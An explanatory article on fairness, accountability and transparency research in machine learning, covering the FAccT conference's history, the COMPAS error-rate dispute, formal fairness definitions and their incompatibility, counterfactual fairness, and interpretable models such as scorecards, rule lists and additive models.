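# Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning: how the field explains and audits a single model, and what happens when the model is reused

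## The research field and what it set out to do

Fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning is a field of research on the computer models that companies and public bodies use to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose job application reaches a recruiter, and which streets the police patrol. Researchers in the field ask whether a model treats some groups worse than others, whether anyone can explain its outputs, and who is responsible when it causes harm. The name comes from the FAT/ML workshops, which began in 2014. The main venue today is the annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), run by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

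A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to records of past cases. It may contain a rule such as "prefer applicants with ten years in the same job" because the rule matched those records, without anyone having written it. Much of the field's work starts from the problem that records of past decisions also contain past discrimination, and a formula that fits them well may repeat that discrimination without anyone intending it.

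### From a workshop to a conference

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on 12 December 2014 in Montreal, during NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences. They announced it on the NIPS site as *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* and described growing anxiety about machine learning in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. They were responding to a White House review of "big data" from earlier that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate unintentionally. Hardt and Barocas posed questions that computer scientists could work on. How can one keep a classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) accurate while removing discriminatory bias? What would a formal definition of fairness look like? Can one test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy?

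*Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on the blog mathbabe by Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who sat on the closing panel, describes the day. Michael Tschantz presented experiments with fake Google users, in which the "men" saw far more ads for coaching for jobs paying over $200,000 than otherwise identical "women". Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let a decision-maker prove it had applied the same procedure to everyone. The panel argued about whether lenders should publish their credit-scoring models, and who would gain if they did.

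The workshops continued at other machine-learning conferences, and in 2018 the organisers added a separate conference, FAT*. It met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February, with 17 peer-reviewed papers. The organisers expected more than 450 people, according to their press release, FAT* (2018). The two best-paper awards went to a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy and a case study of a risk-prediction tool for child-protection hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference joined the ACM in 2019 and became FAccT straight after its 2020 meeting in Barcelona, as the attendee Hongsup Shin (2020) recorded in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*. It has grown quickly since, with 812 full papers submitted in 2025 and 985 in 2026. FAccT (2026) accepted 325 of the 2026 submissions.

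### A lender's model

One example can introduce most of the field's vocabulary. Suppose a lender has records of 50,000 past loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts, years in the current job and postcode, and whether they repaid. The lender trains a model on these records. For a new applicant with inputs $x$, the model returns a score $s(x)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that they will repay. The lender picks a threshold $t$ and approves everyone with $s(x) \ge t$. The score and threshold together make a classifier, because they sort applicants into two classes.

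Training does not settle the threshold. If the lender earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $2,000 on a default, its expected gain from an applicant is

$$500\,s(x) - 2000\,(1 - s(x)),$$

which is positive only when $s(x)$ is above 0.8. A lender that loses less on each default would set $t$ lower. An applicant with a score of 0.75 could therefore get a refusal from one bank and a loan from another, although both run exactly the same model.

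Race and sex are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Leaving them out of a model's inputs often fails to prevent such treatment. Sorelle Friedler explained why at the 2014 workshop, using the example of a model that sorts résumés. Even with race removed, the effect of past racism can remain through a proxy, an input correlated with race, such as zip code. Suppose the lender's model takes 0.1 off the score of everyone in one postcode, where 90% of group A live but only 10% of group B. Group A then loses 0.09 on average and group B 0.01, although race appears nowhere in the formula. Deleting the postcode would help here, but income and years in a job also carry some information about race, and they make up much of the information the lender has about applicants.

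How much an outsider can find out depends on access. With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. She could submit two invented applications that differ only in the postcode and compare the scores, which is enough to discover that the postcode moves the score by 0.1. Fuller access means seeing the formula, the loan records behind it, or the lender's reasons for choosing 0.8. To learn why the postcode moves the score, she would probably need the records.

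People also want different things explained. An applicant who scored 0.74 wants to understand the decision about her, while a regulator wants to know how the model behaves across all applicants. An answer to one may be useless to the other, because a complicated model can give the same input different weight for different people. For example, debts might matter a great deal at low incomes and hardly at all at high ones.

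There are two ways to supply such explanations. The lender can use an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow. The usual case is a scorecard, which adds points for years in the job and subtracts points for each missed payment, with approval at 100. Or the lender can train a model too large to follow, such as the average of 500 branching flow-charts, and then apply a separate method to produce an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. Foster Provost described one at the 2014 workshop, for a model that guessed from people's Facebook "likes" whether they were gay. His method listed the likes that had added most to the prediction, in order. At the 2020 tutorial on industry practice that Shin attended, the presenters concentrated on post-hoc methods. Their example marks the regions of a retinal image behind a model's estimate of how severe an eye disease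 is. Shin noted that the method does not explain the model as a whole.

The difference matters because an interpretable model's explanation is the calculation itself, so it cannot misdescribe that calculation as a post-hoc explanation can. But insisting on an interpretable model rules out many models, some of which may predict better. Neither kind of explanation shows that a decision was fair. For example, a scorecard can be easy to read and still deduct points for a postcode.

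### Five principles for developers

Thirteen people, among them Barocas, Friedler and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, set out what a responsible developer should do. In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues start from the premise that a human is always ultimately responsible, so that "The algorithm did it" is no excuse. They then give five principles of equal weight:

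- Responsibility: offer people a visible way to seek redress, and name someone inside the organisation who must put problems right in good time.
- Explainability: explain the decisions, and the data behind them, to the people concerned in non-technical terms. Developers who use machine learning should consider whether a directly interpretable model would do.
- Accuracy: find, log and state the sources of error and uncertainty. One suggested step is to check a random sample of the data by hand and publish the error rate.
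- Auditability: let third parties probe the system, with documentation, a technical interface for sending it queries, and terms of use that allow research audits.
- Fairness: ensure that decisions have no discriminatory or unjust impact across groups. Developers should calculate error rates for each group and keep the types of error apart, since a wrong refusal and a wrong approval hurt different people.

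The developer would record all this in a social impact statement, revisit it at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and make it public when the system goes live. Diakopoulos and colleagues deliberately left some terms vague so that the principles would apply widely. But this leaves "unjust impact" undefined, so a lender could pick whichever measure of fairness its model passes. The lender would also write its own statement, and the scheme neither requires it to write one nor penalises it for a bad one.

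### What the researchers studied

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) labelled by topic all 224 papers from the conference's first four years, 2018 to 2021, allowing several labels per paper. Fairness came up in 69% of papers, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%. Most of the fairness papers examined differences in outcomes between social groups, and few examined whether the procedure was fair. The most common transparency topic was explaining models. Most of the accountability work proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards and contained little on regulation or how to enforce it.

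Three public datasets recur in this work. Adult Income comes from US census records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS holds records of criminal defendants in Florida, with a commercial tool's scores for their risk of reoffending. German Credit labels loan applicants as good or bad risks. Laufer and colleagues found 75 papers that used an off-the-shelf dataset and another 23 that used original empirical data. Among the 75, Adult Income appeared in 14 (18.7%), COMPAS in 13 (17.3%) and German Credit in 8 (10.7%). Reliance on these datasets was therefore heavy within the experimental work but not across the conference as a whole.

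Members of the field had complained for some time that it focused too much on mathematical formulations of outcome fairness and too little on governance, meaning the laws and institutions that control how organisations use AI. The organisers of the last FAT/ML workshop of the period raised a similar doubt in their call for papers, FAT/ML (2018): "Are there any dangers in turning questions of fairness into computational problems?" Laufer and colleagues concluded that the complaint was largely right, and that quantitative work on fairness had displaced wider discussion of policy. They also surveyed members, but only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, and none of those described themselves as conservative or libertarian. Respondents thought the conference had done well at exposing them to other disciplines (mean 3.95 out of 5), but gave a lower rating to the effect of the mix of disciplines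 on peer review (3.11).

The conference was already changing while the critics were writing. For 2020 the organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and sessions for critiques of the field itself. In their next call for papers, FAccT (2020), they especially welcomed work on dimensions "beyond individual decisions". In Laufer and colleagues' own data, accountability became a more common topic every year from 2018 to 2021, and legal, social-science and ethics papers increased too.

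It is harder to tell whether governance has caught up since then, because the later counts use different categories. Of the 325 papers accepted in 2026, 115 had evaluation as their primary focus area, 78 experiences and interactions, 40 power and practice, and 30 (about 9%) law and policy. Laufer and colleagues had classed 9.9% of the earlier papers as law, but they could give a paper several labels, whereas the 2026 chairs counted only its primary area, so the similarity between the two figures proves little. Evaluation is clearly still the field's main focus. The chairs of FAccT (2025) found that more than half of that year's submissions carried the evaluation tag, which made the tag nearly useless for assigning reviewers.

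Other reviews give limited support to the same conclusion. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) read a small, selective set of 43 papers on trustworthiness from FAccT and its sister conference AIES, and judged that researchers still often favoured technical precision over social and ethical considerations. In the wider literature, *Whose fairness?* (2026) classified 692 papers on AI bias, placing 46.1% under general methods for fairness and bias mitigation, not tied to a particular application, and 21.8% under language models and language processing. However, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) reviewed 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers and found that governance was a recurring concern, mainly as a way to assign liability and keep organisations accountable, though they did not publish a trend by year.

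Members remain divided about what the conference is for. For *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) ran an online poll in which 128 people voted on 59 statements about the conference. Voters agreed that it should be open and welcoming, and that it tilts towards the United States and the West. They split over corporate money and whether FAccT should seek practical impact beyond the meeting. Dudy and colleagues could not tell how well the 128 represented the membership. On this evidence, the field has broadened a good deal since 2018, but none of these counts shows that the balance between measurement and governance has shifted much since 2021.

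### One model, one task

Most of the field's early tools are single-model methods, which explain or audit one trained model by considering only that model, its inputs and its outputs. A model's original setting is the task, population, institution and users for which someone built and tested it. The lender's model, for example, was built to predict whether the kind of people who apply to this lender will repay a certain kind of loan, and the lender's own staff read the scores.

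The field had good reasons to begin with a single model used for a single kind of decision. In most of the systems that worried people in 2014, one organisation used one tool for one kind of decision, and a court or regulator would naturally ask whether that tool discriminated. Fairness measures also depend on a specific use. A researcher can calculate the share of creditworthy applicants from group A whom the lender refuses only after somebody has fixed the applicants, the meaning of "creditworthy" and the threshold. The public datasets probably helped as well, since each supplies a single table of people and an outcome to predict, which lets a researcher train and test a classifier without dealing with a bank or a court.

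Such a result describes the model in its setting. If the applicants or the threshold change, the refusal rates can change even when the formula stays the same. The settings that researchers chose were also mostly Western. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) examined which populations were studied in 416 of the conference's papers from 2018 to 2022. According to the figures in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), 84% of FAccT studies looked only at Western populations, compared with 76% at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

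Some researchers noticed early that models are used outside the places where they were developed. At the 2020 conference, Javier Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues examined automated hiring systems developed by companies in the United States but used by employers in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, where laws on transparency and data protection were quite different.

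## Measuring whether a model treats groups differently

Researchers test for unequal treatment by comparing a model's predictions with what later happened, group by group. The most disputed case is COMPAS, the tool behind one of the field's standard datasets, which scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica looked up which defendants in Broward County, Florida, had a new arrest within two years of their score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts:

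| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

A false positive is someone the tool labeled higher risk who had no new arrest, and a false negative is someone it labeled low risk who had one. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of people without a new arrest who were labeled higher risk, was 805/1,795 = 45% for black defendants and 349/1,488 = 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of people with a new arrest who were labeled low risk, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labeled higher risk who had a new arrest, was 63% and 59%, respectively. The base rate, the share of each group with a new arrest,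 was 51% and 39%.

### The main definitions

Most definitions of fairness require one of these fractions to be equal across groups. Here $A$ is the group, $Y = 1$ means the person has the outcome, and $\hat{Y} = 1$ means the model predicts it. A positive prediction is bad for a defendant but good for a loan applicant whose lender predicts repayment.

Demographic parity requires positive predictions at the same rate in each group:

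$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

COMPAS fails demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, because it labeled 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants higher risk. The formula doesn't include actual outcomes. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that a lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages matched. Even a perfect predictor fails if base rates differ between groups.

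Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead, which makes the comparison separately among people who have the outcome and people who do not:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

Both groups then have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate ($1 - \text{FNR}$). A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. For a lender, this means people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to.

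Predictive parity requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=b).$$

Calibration within groups applies to a score $S$ between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no prediction. It requires

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = s$$

for every score and every group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome in each. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes. Suppose a court flags everyone who scores 0.6 or more. If all the flagged people in group A score 0.6, while half of those in group B score 0.6 and half 0.9, the PPV is 60% in A and 75% in B.

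Other papers often refer to these measures by family. In *The Fairness Field Guide*, Carey and Wu (2022) class demographic parity as "independence", equalised odds as "separation", and predictive parity and calibration as "sufficiency". They also warn that such statistics protect only the average member of a group.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had made a similar complaint about demographic parity. For example, a firm could interview the right number of minority candidates while deliberately picking weak ones, and then cite their failure as a reason to discriminate later. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, under which similar people must get similar treatment:

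$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

Here $M(x)$ is the probabilities the model assigns to the possible outcomes for person $x$, $D$ measures how far apart two people's probabilities are, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task. If two applicants are 0.1 apart under $d$ and the model approves one with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.6, the gap of 0.3 exceeds 0.1 and breaks the rule.

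The metric $d$ is difficult to choose. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) suggests comparing job applicants by education and experience, but if one group had worse access to good schools, that choice already decides much of what people disagree about. Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying the metric was among the hardest parts of their scheme. They hoped a regulator or civil rights organisation would propose one and keep it open to public debate.

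### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and analysed only those assessed before trial. It classed medium and high scores as "higher risk" because the developer, Northpointe, told users that supervision agencies took more interest in them than in low scores. It concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled higher risk as white defendants who did not reoffend, while white reoffenders were labelled low risk more often than black reoffenders.

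Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion and defended the tool by claiming predictive parity and "accuracy equity", meaning that the scores separate reoffenders from others about equally well in each group. ProPublica's own figures give both claims some support. The PPVs were close, and the score correctly ranks two randomly chosen defendants about 62% of the time for either race.

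Both calculations can be right because they divide the same 805 people by different totals. ProPublica divided by the 1,795 black defendants who had no new arrest. Predictive parity depends on their share of the 2,174 black defendants labeled higher risk. A defendant who won't reoffend has reason to care about ProPublica's figure, while a judge reading a score needs to know what it predicts.

Northpointe also objected to the cut-off and the neglect of base rates. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that counting only high scores raised the disparity in false positives to about three to one. They also compared likelihood ratios, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which were 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. From this they wrongly inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend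 than a black defendant with one. In their own table of counts, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a label raises the odds of reoffending, and black defendants in the data started from higher odds.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. If such a file contains too many reoffenders, its base rates and PPVs are too high, but the false positive rate does not change because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

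### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that some conflict of this kind was unavoidable. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. There are $pN$ reoffenders, and the tool catches a share $1 - \text{FNR}$ of them, so the number of true positives is $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$. Among the people it flags, the ratio of false to true positives is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

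$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must normally differ.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and a tool with a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
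| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders whom it misses | 100 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders whom it flags | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5% without changing the PPV, the tool could wrongly flag only 25 people and therefore correctly flag only 100, so it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. The gap depends on the base rate in each group, so it can also change when the tool is used in a new place.

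Under this identity, base rates account for only part of the COMPAS disparity. Using ProPublica's counts, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.91. The rest of the disparity arises mainly because the tool flagged 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. Using a different cut-off for each group could have changed those percentages.

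Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. The three conditions they considered are calibration within groups, equal average scores in both groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores in both groups for people who do not. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

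The reason fits in a few lines. Let $u$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $v$ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$pu + (1-p)v = p, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad (1-p)v = p(1-u).$$

If two groups have different values of $p$ but the same $u$ and $v$, the equation can hold for both only when $v = 0$ and $u = 1$, which means everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. This limit applies however the scores are produced, even if a panel of judges estimates the risks as percentages.

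Chouldechova's identity has a slightly wider exception. If the PPV is 100%, the right-hand side is zero whatever the base rate. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly can therefore have equal error rates and PPVs in both groups even if it misses some reoffenders, though few real tools come close to a PPV of 100%.

### Choosing a measure

One reply to these results is to choose the measure according to the harm at stake. Chouldechova calculated this harm for sentencing. Suppose judges add 12 months for every higher-risk label. At the COMPAS error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average $12 \times (0.449 - 0.235) \approx 2.6$ months more than white defendants. This is a strong reason to care about false positives when a label brings punishment. But some probation services use risk scores to decide who gets help, and there the people who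 lose out are those wrongly rated as low risk.

In lending, the worst error for an applicant is usually being refused a loan they would have repaid, and *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends equal opportunity for such cases. Hardt and colleagues tried equal opportunity on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for everyone, black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity closes that gap by giving each racial group its own cut-off, so the lender has to use race in its decisions. Demographic parity makes more sense in hiring or university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional numbers. Chouldechova found demographic parity hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

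Harm is a good guide when people agree about which error is worse, but in criminal justice they often do not. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the two errors harm different people.

Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) try to make the choice more systematic in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, since revised. They offer a flowchart built on twelve criteria, including how one assesses and selects the model and what biases the data contain. They argue that developers need one because the EU's AI Act requires them to document how a high-risk system performs for particular groups but defines neither bias nor fairness. A flowchart should make the choice easier to inspect, but it cannot determine how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one reoffender.

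Another reply is to accept approximate equality. Carey and Wu describe versions of demographic parity with a fixed tolerance, in line with the four-fifths rule in American discrimination law. How much this helps depends on the base rates. With the same PPV and FNR as in the example above, base rates of 22% and 20% produce false positive rates of 5.6% and 5%. Most people would probably accept that gap, and in a small dataset it could be sampling error. Base rates of 50% and 20% produce a gap of 15 points. Kleinberg and colleagues proved more generally that all three of their conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

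In one of FAccT's 2026 tutorials, Lesia Semenova and Chudi Zhong taught that many models can be about equally accurate on the same data and still differ in fairness. A developer can therefore look for a fairer model before accepting a loss of accuracy. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, had criticised the field for assuming that fairness and accuracy were opposed. Any model found this way must still satisfy Chouldechova's identity, but the gaps between groups might well be smaller.

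### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, rejected the recorded outcome as the standard of fairness. If race affects who defaults, for instance because prejudiced employers turn people away, then a lender that predicts defaults accurately passes that prejudice on. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group:

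$$P(\hat{Y}_b = 1 \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_a = 1 \mid x, a).$$

Here $a$ is her actual group and $x$ her other observed characteristics. $\hat{Y}_b$ is the prediction she would get if her group were set to $b$ and everything that depends on it changed too, while unobserved background factors stayed the same.

In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges them. To test a price, one can estimate how aggressive a driver is from her race and car, then work out which car she would have bought if her race were different and check whether the price changes. In a simple linear model, the insurer can make its prices fair by adding race as an input, because the formula can then correct for the part of the colour preference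 that is associated with race.

On this view the impossibility results matter less, because neither equalised odds nor predictive parity should be measured against an outcome that race has influenced. But the approach requires a causal model of how race affects everything else, which nobody can confirm from the data alone. The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only factors that the protected attribute does not influence, which for race would probably exclude most of what a lender knows.

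Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that one cannot switch a person's sex or race while leaving the rest of the causal model intact. They discuss a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal diagram treats choice of department as a separate effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in that society, so it is not coherent to compare her with someone who differs only in sex.

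*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes a narrower point with the example of a man who has a 60% chance of getting a loan. Changing only his recorded sex doesn't test whether the model is fair, because as a woman he would probably have had different job opportunities and a different income. Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness allows for those differences, so the example is a problem for careless tests more than for the definition. But it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) answers that objection more directly with "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and trace a different race or sex back to different background conditions. This avoids assuming that race can change separately from everything else, but researchers must still decide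 which background conditions to vary. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same problem as choosing which imagined worlds count as close to ours.

### What the measurements leave unexplained

Group measures can show whether a model's results differ between groups, and by how much, but not why. Hardt and colleagues proved this with two invented cases. In one, the best score combines an applicant's financial record with her group, or with a stand-in such as the language she speaks at home. In the other, repayment depends only on income, which happens to differ between groups, and the best score is income alone. Many people would call the first score profiling and accept the second. Yet group, outcome and score are distributed identically in both cases, so any measure computed from those three gives the same result. Seeing the inputs as well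 hardly helps unless one knows what they mean or how they affect each other.

The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Cooper and Abrams give the example of American lenders that marked qualified black applicants as likely defaulters. A model that learned from those records and refused similar applicants would count as correct, and a test for equal opportunity would miss the harm. The COMPAS data may have the same problem, because ProPublica could observe new arrests but not new crimes. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher base rate of arrest even if they offend no more than anyone else.

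To find the cause of a gap between groups, a researcher needs to know how the records came about and how the model uses its inputs. At FAccT in 2026, Fanny Jourdan and Antonin Poché taught methods for tracing such gaps to the words or concepts that a language model relies on.

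## Models simple enough to read

A developer who wants to see how a model uses its inputs can build an interpretable one. Scorecards, rule lists and generalised additive models are common choices for tabular data. The algorithm that fits each one limits its size or form to keep it readable.

### Scorecards

Criminologists and doctors wrote scorecards by hand long before algorithms did. A card from 1928 for predicting parole violations added points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Modern cards look similar, but an algorithm picks the items and the points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a card with five items that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, for example, and being 40 or older subtracts one. Totals run from −1 to 4, and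 the risks on the card follow the formula

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - \text{score}}}.$$

A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9%, while a 20-year-old with none scores 1, which means a risk of 50%. Anyone who reads the card can see that the difference is due to age alone, and can object to it.

The algorithm behind the card, RiskSLIM, chooses the points $b_j$ for each possible item $x_j$ by minimising

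$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-y_i \textstyle\sum_j b_j x_{ij}\big)\Big) + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of non-zero } b_j),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for people who had a new arrest and −1 for the rest. The first part grows when the card makes bad predictions, especially confident ones. The second charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every item, so an item stays only if it improves the predictions by more than that.

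The points must also be whole numbers from −10 to 10, which makes the problem much harder to solve. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is quicker but tends to give a less accurate card. RiskSLIM can find the best card, or nearly the best, within a few minutes for a moderate number of variables, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to make a card by hand.

### Rule lists

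A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an algorithm called CORELS and ran it on ProPublica's records from Broward County. It produced this list for predicting a new arrest within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
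2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

A reader can trace individual cases through the list. Line 1 flags a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but a woman of the same age and record reaches line 4, so the list explicitly uses sex, a protected attribute. A 20-year-old woman with three prior offences also reaches line 4, yet line 2 would flag her once she turned 21. That is probably an accident of how the algorithm grouped ages, and a judge reading the list could notice it.

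CORELS minimises the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, plus a penalty for each of its $K$ rules:

$$R = \text{error} + \lambda K.$$

In their accuracy tests, Angelino and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.005, so an extra rule had to prevent errors on at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people. They gave CORELS around 122 possible conditions, enough to make 1.8 million different lists of three. CORELS avoids checking every list by building them one rule at a time. Later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistakes, so if an unfinished list's errors and penalties already add up to more than those of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards it and every list that begins the same way. When no lists are left to check, the remaining one is provably the best that those conditions allow on the training data.

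This proof is useful because the older methods add rules greedily. When one of them performs badly, nobody can tell whether short lists are inadequate for the problem or the search missed a good list.

The CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average for people outside the training data, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, with a standard deviation of almost two points across ten splits of the data. Predicting "no new arrest" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time. Random forests, which average the predictions of many branching flowcharts, did not do significantly better either. All these figures come from the two-year data in which Barenstein found a mistake, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages.

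The lists also had much the same racial gaps in error rates as COMPAS, but a reader can see the immediate reason. The lists rely almost entirely on age and past crimes, and Black defendants in the data were younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6). When Angelino and colleagues offered race as an input, none of the best lists included it. However, a reader can't tell from a list whether police recorded those past crimes evenly. Angelino and colleagues also warn that the lists only predict, and should not guide policy as if they described causes.

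### Additive models and the asthma case

A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the predicted probability, $g$ converts it to log-odds, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the amount that input $j$ contributes at its current value. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A version called GA²M adds a few terms for pairs of inputs, which a developer can display as heat maps. The fitting algorithm minimises prediction error while smoothing or averaging out erratic curves. A model may have dozens of terms, but none may combine more than two inputs, so a reader can compare each term's graph with what is already known about the subject.

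The standard example comes from an American project of the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, but another method produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home, and without intensive care their risk was much higher than average.

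The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a neural network, but they chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, which would have made their risk look lower. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed such errors, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. On those data, a model looks more accurate if it predicts that asthma lowers risk.

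Caruana and colleagues later fitted a GA²M to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model had 46 single-input curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. They compared models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| GA²M | 0.858 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
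| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the GA²M came close to them too. It had learned the same asthma effect, but this time the effect was visible on a graph. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chest pain or chronic lung disease, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

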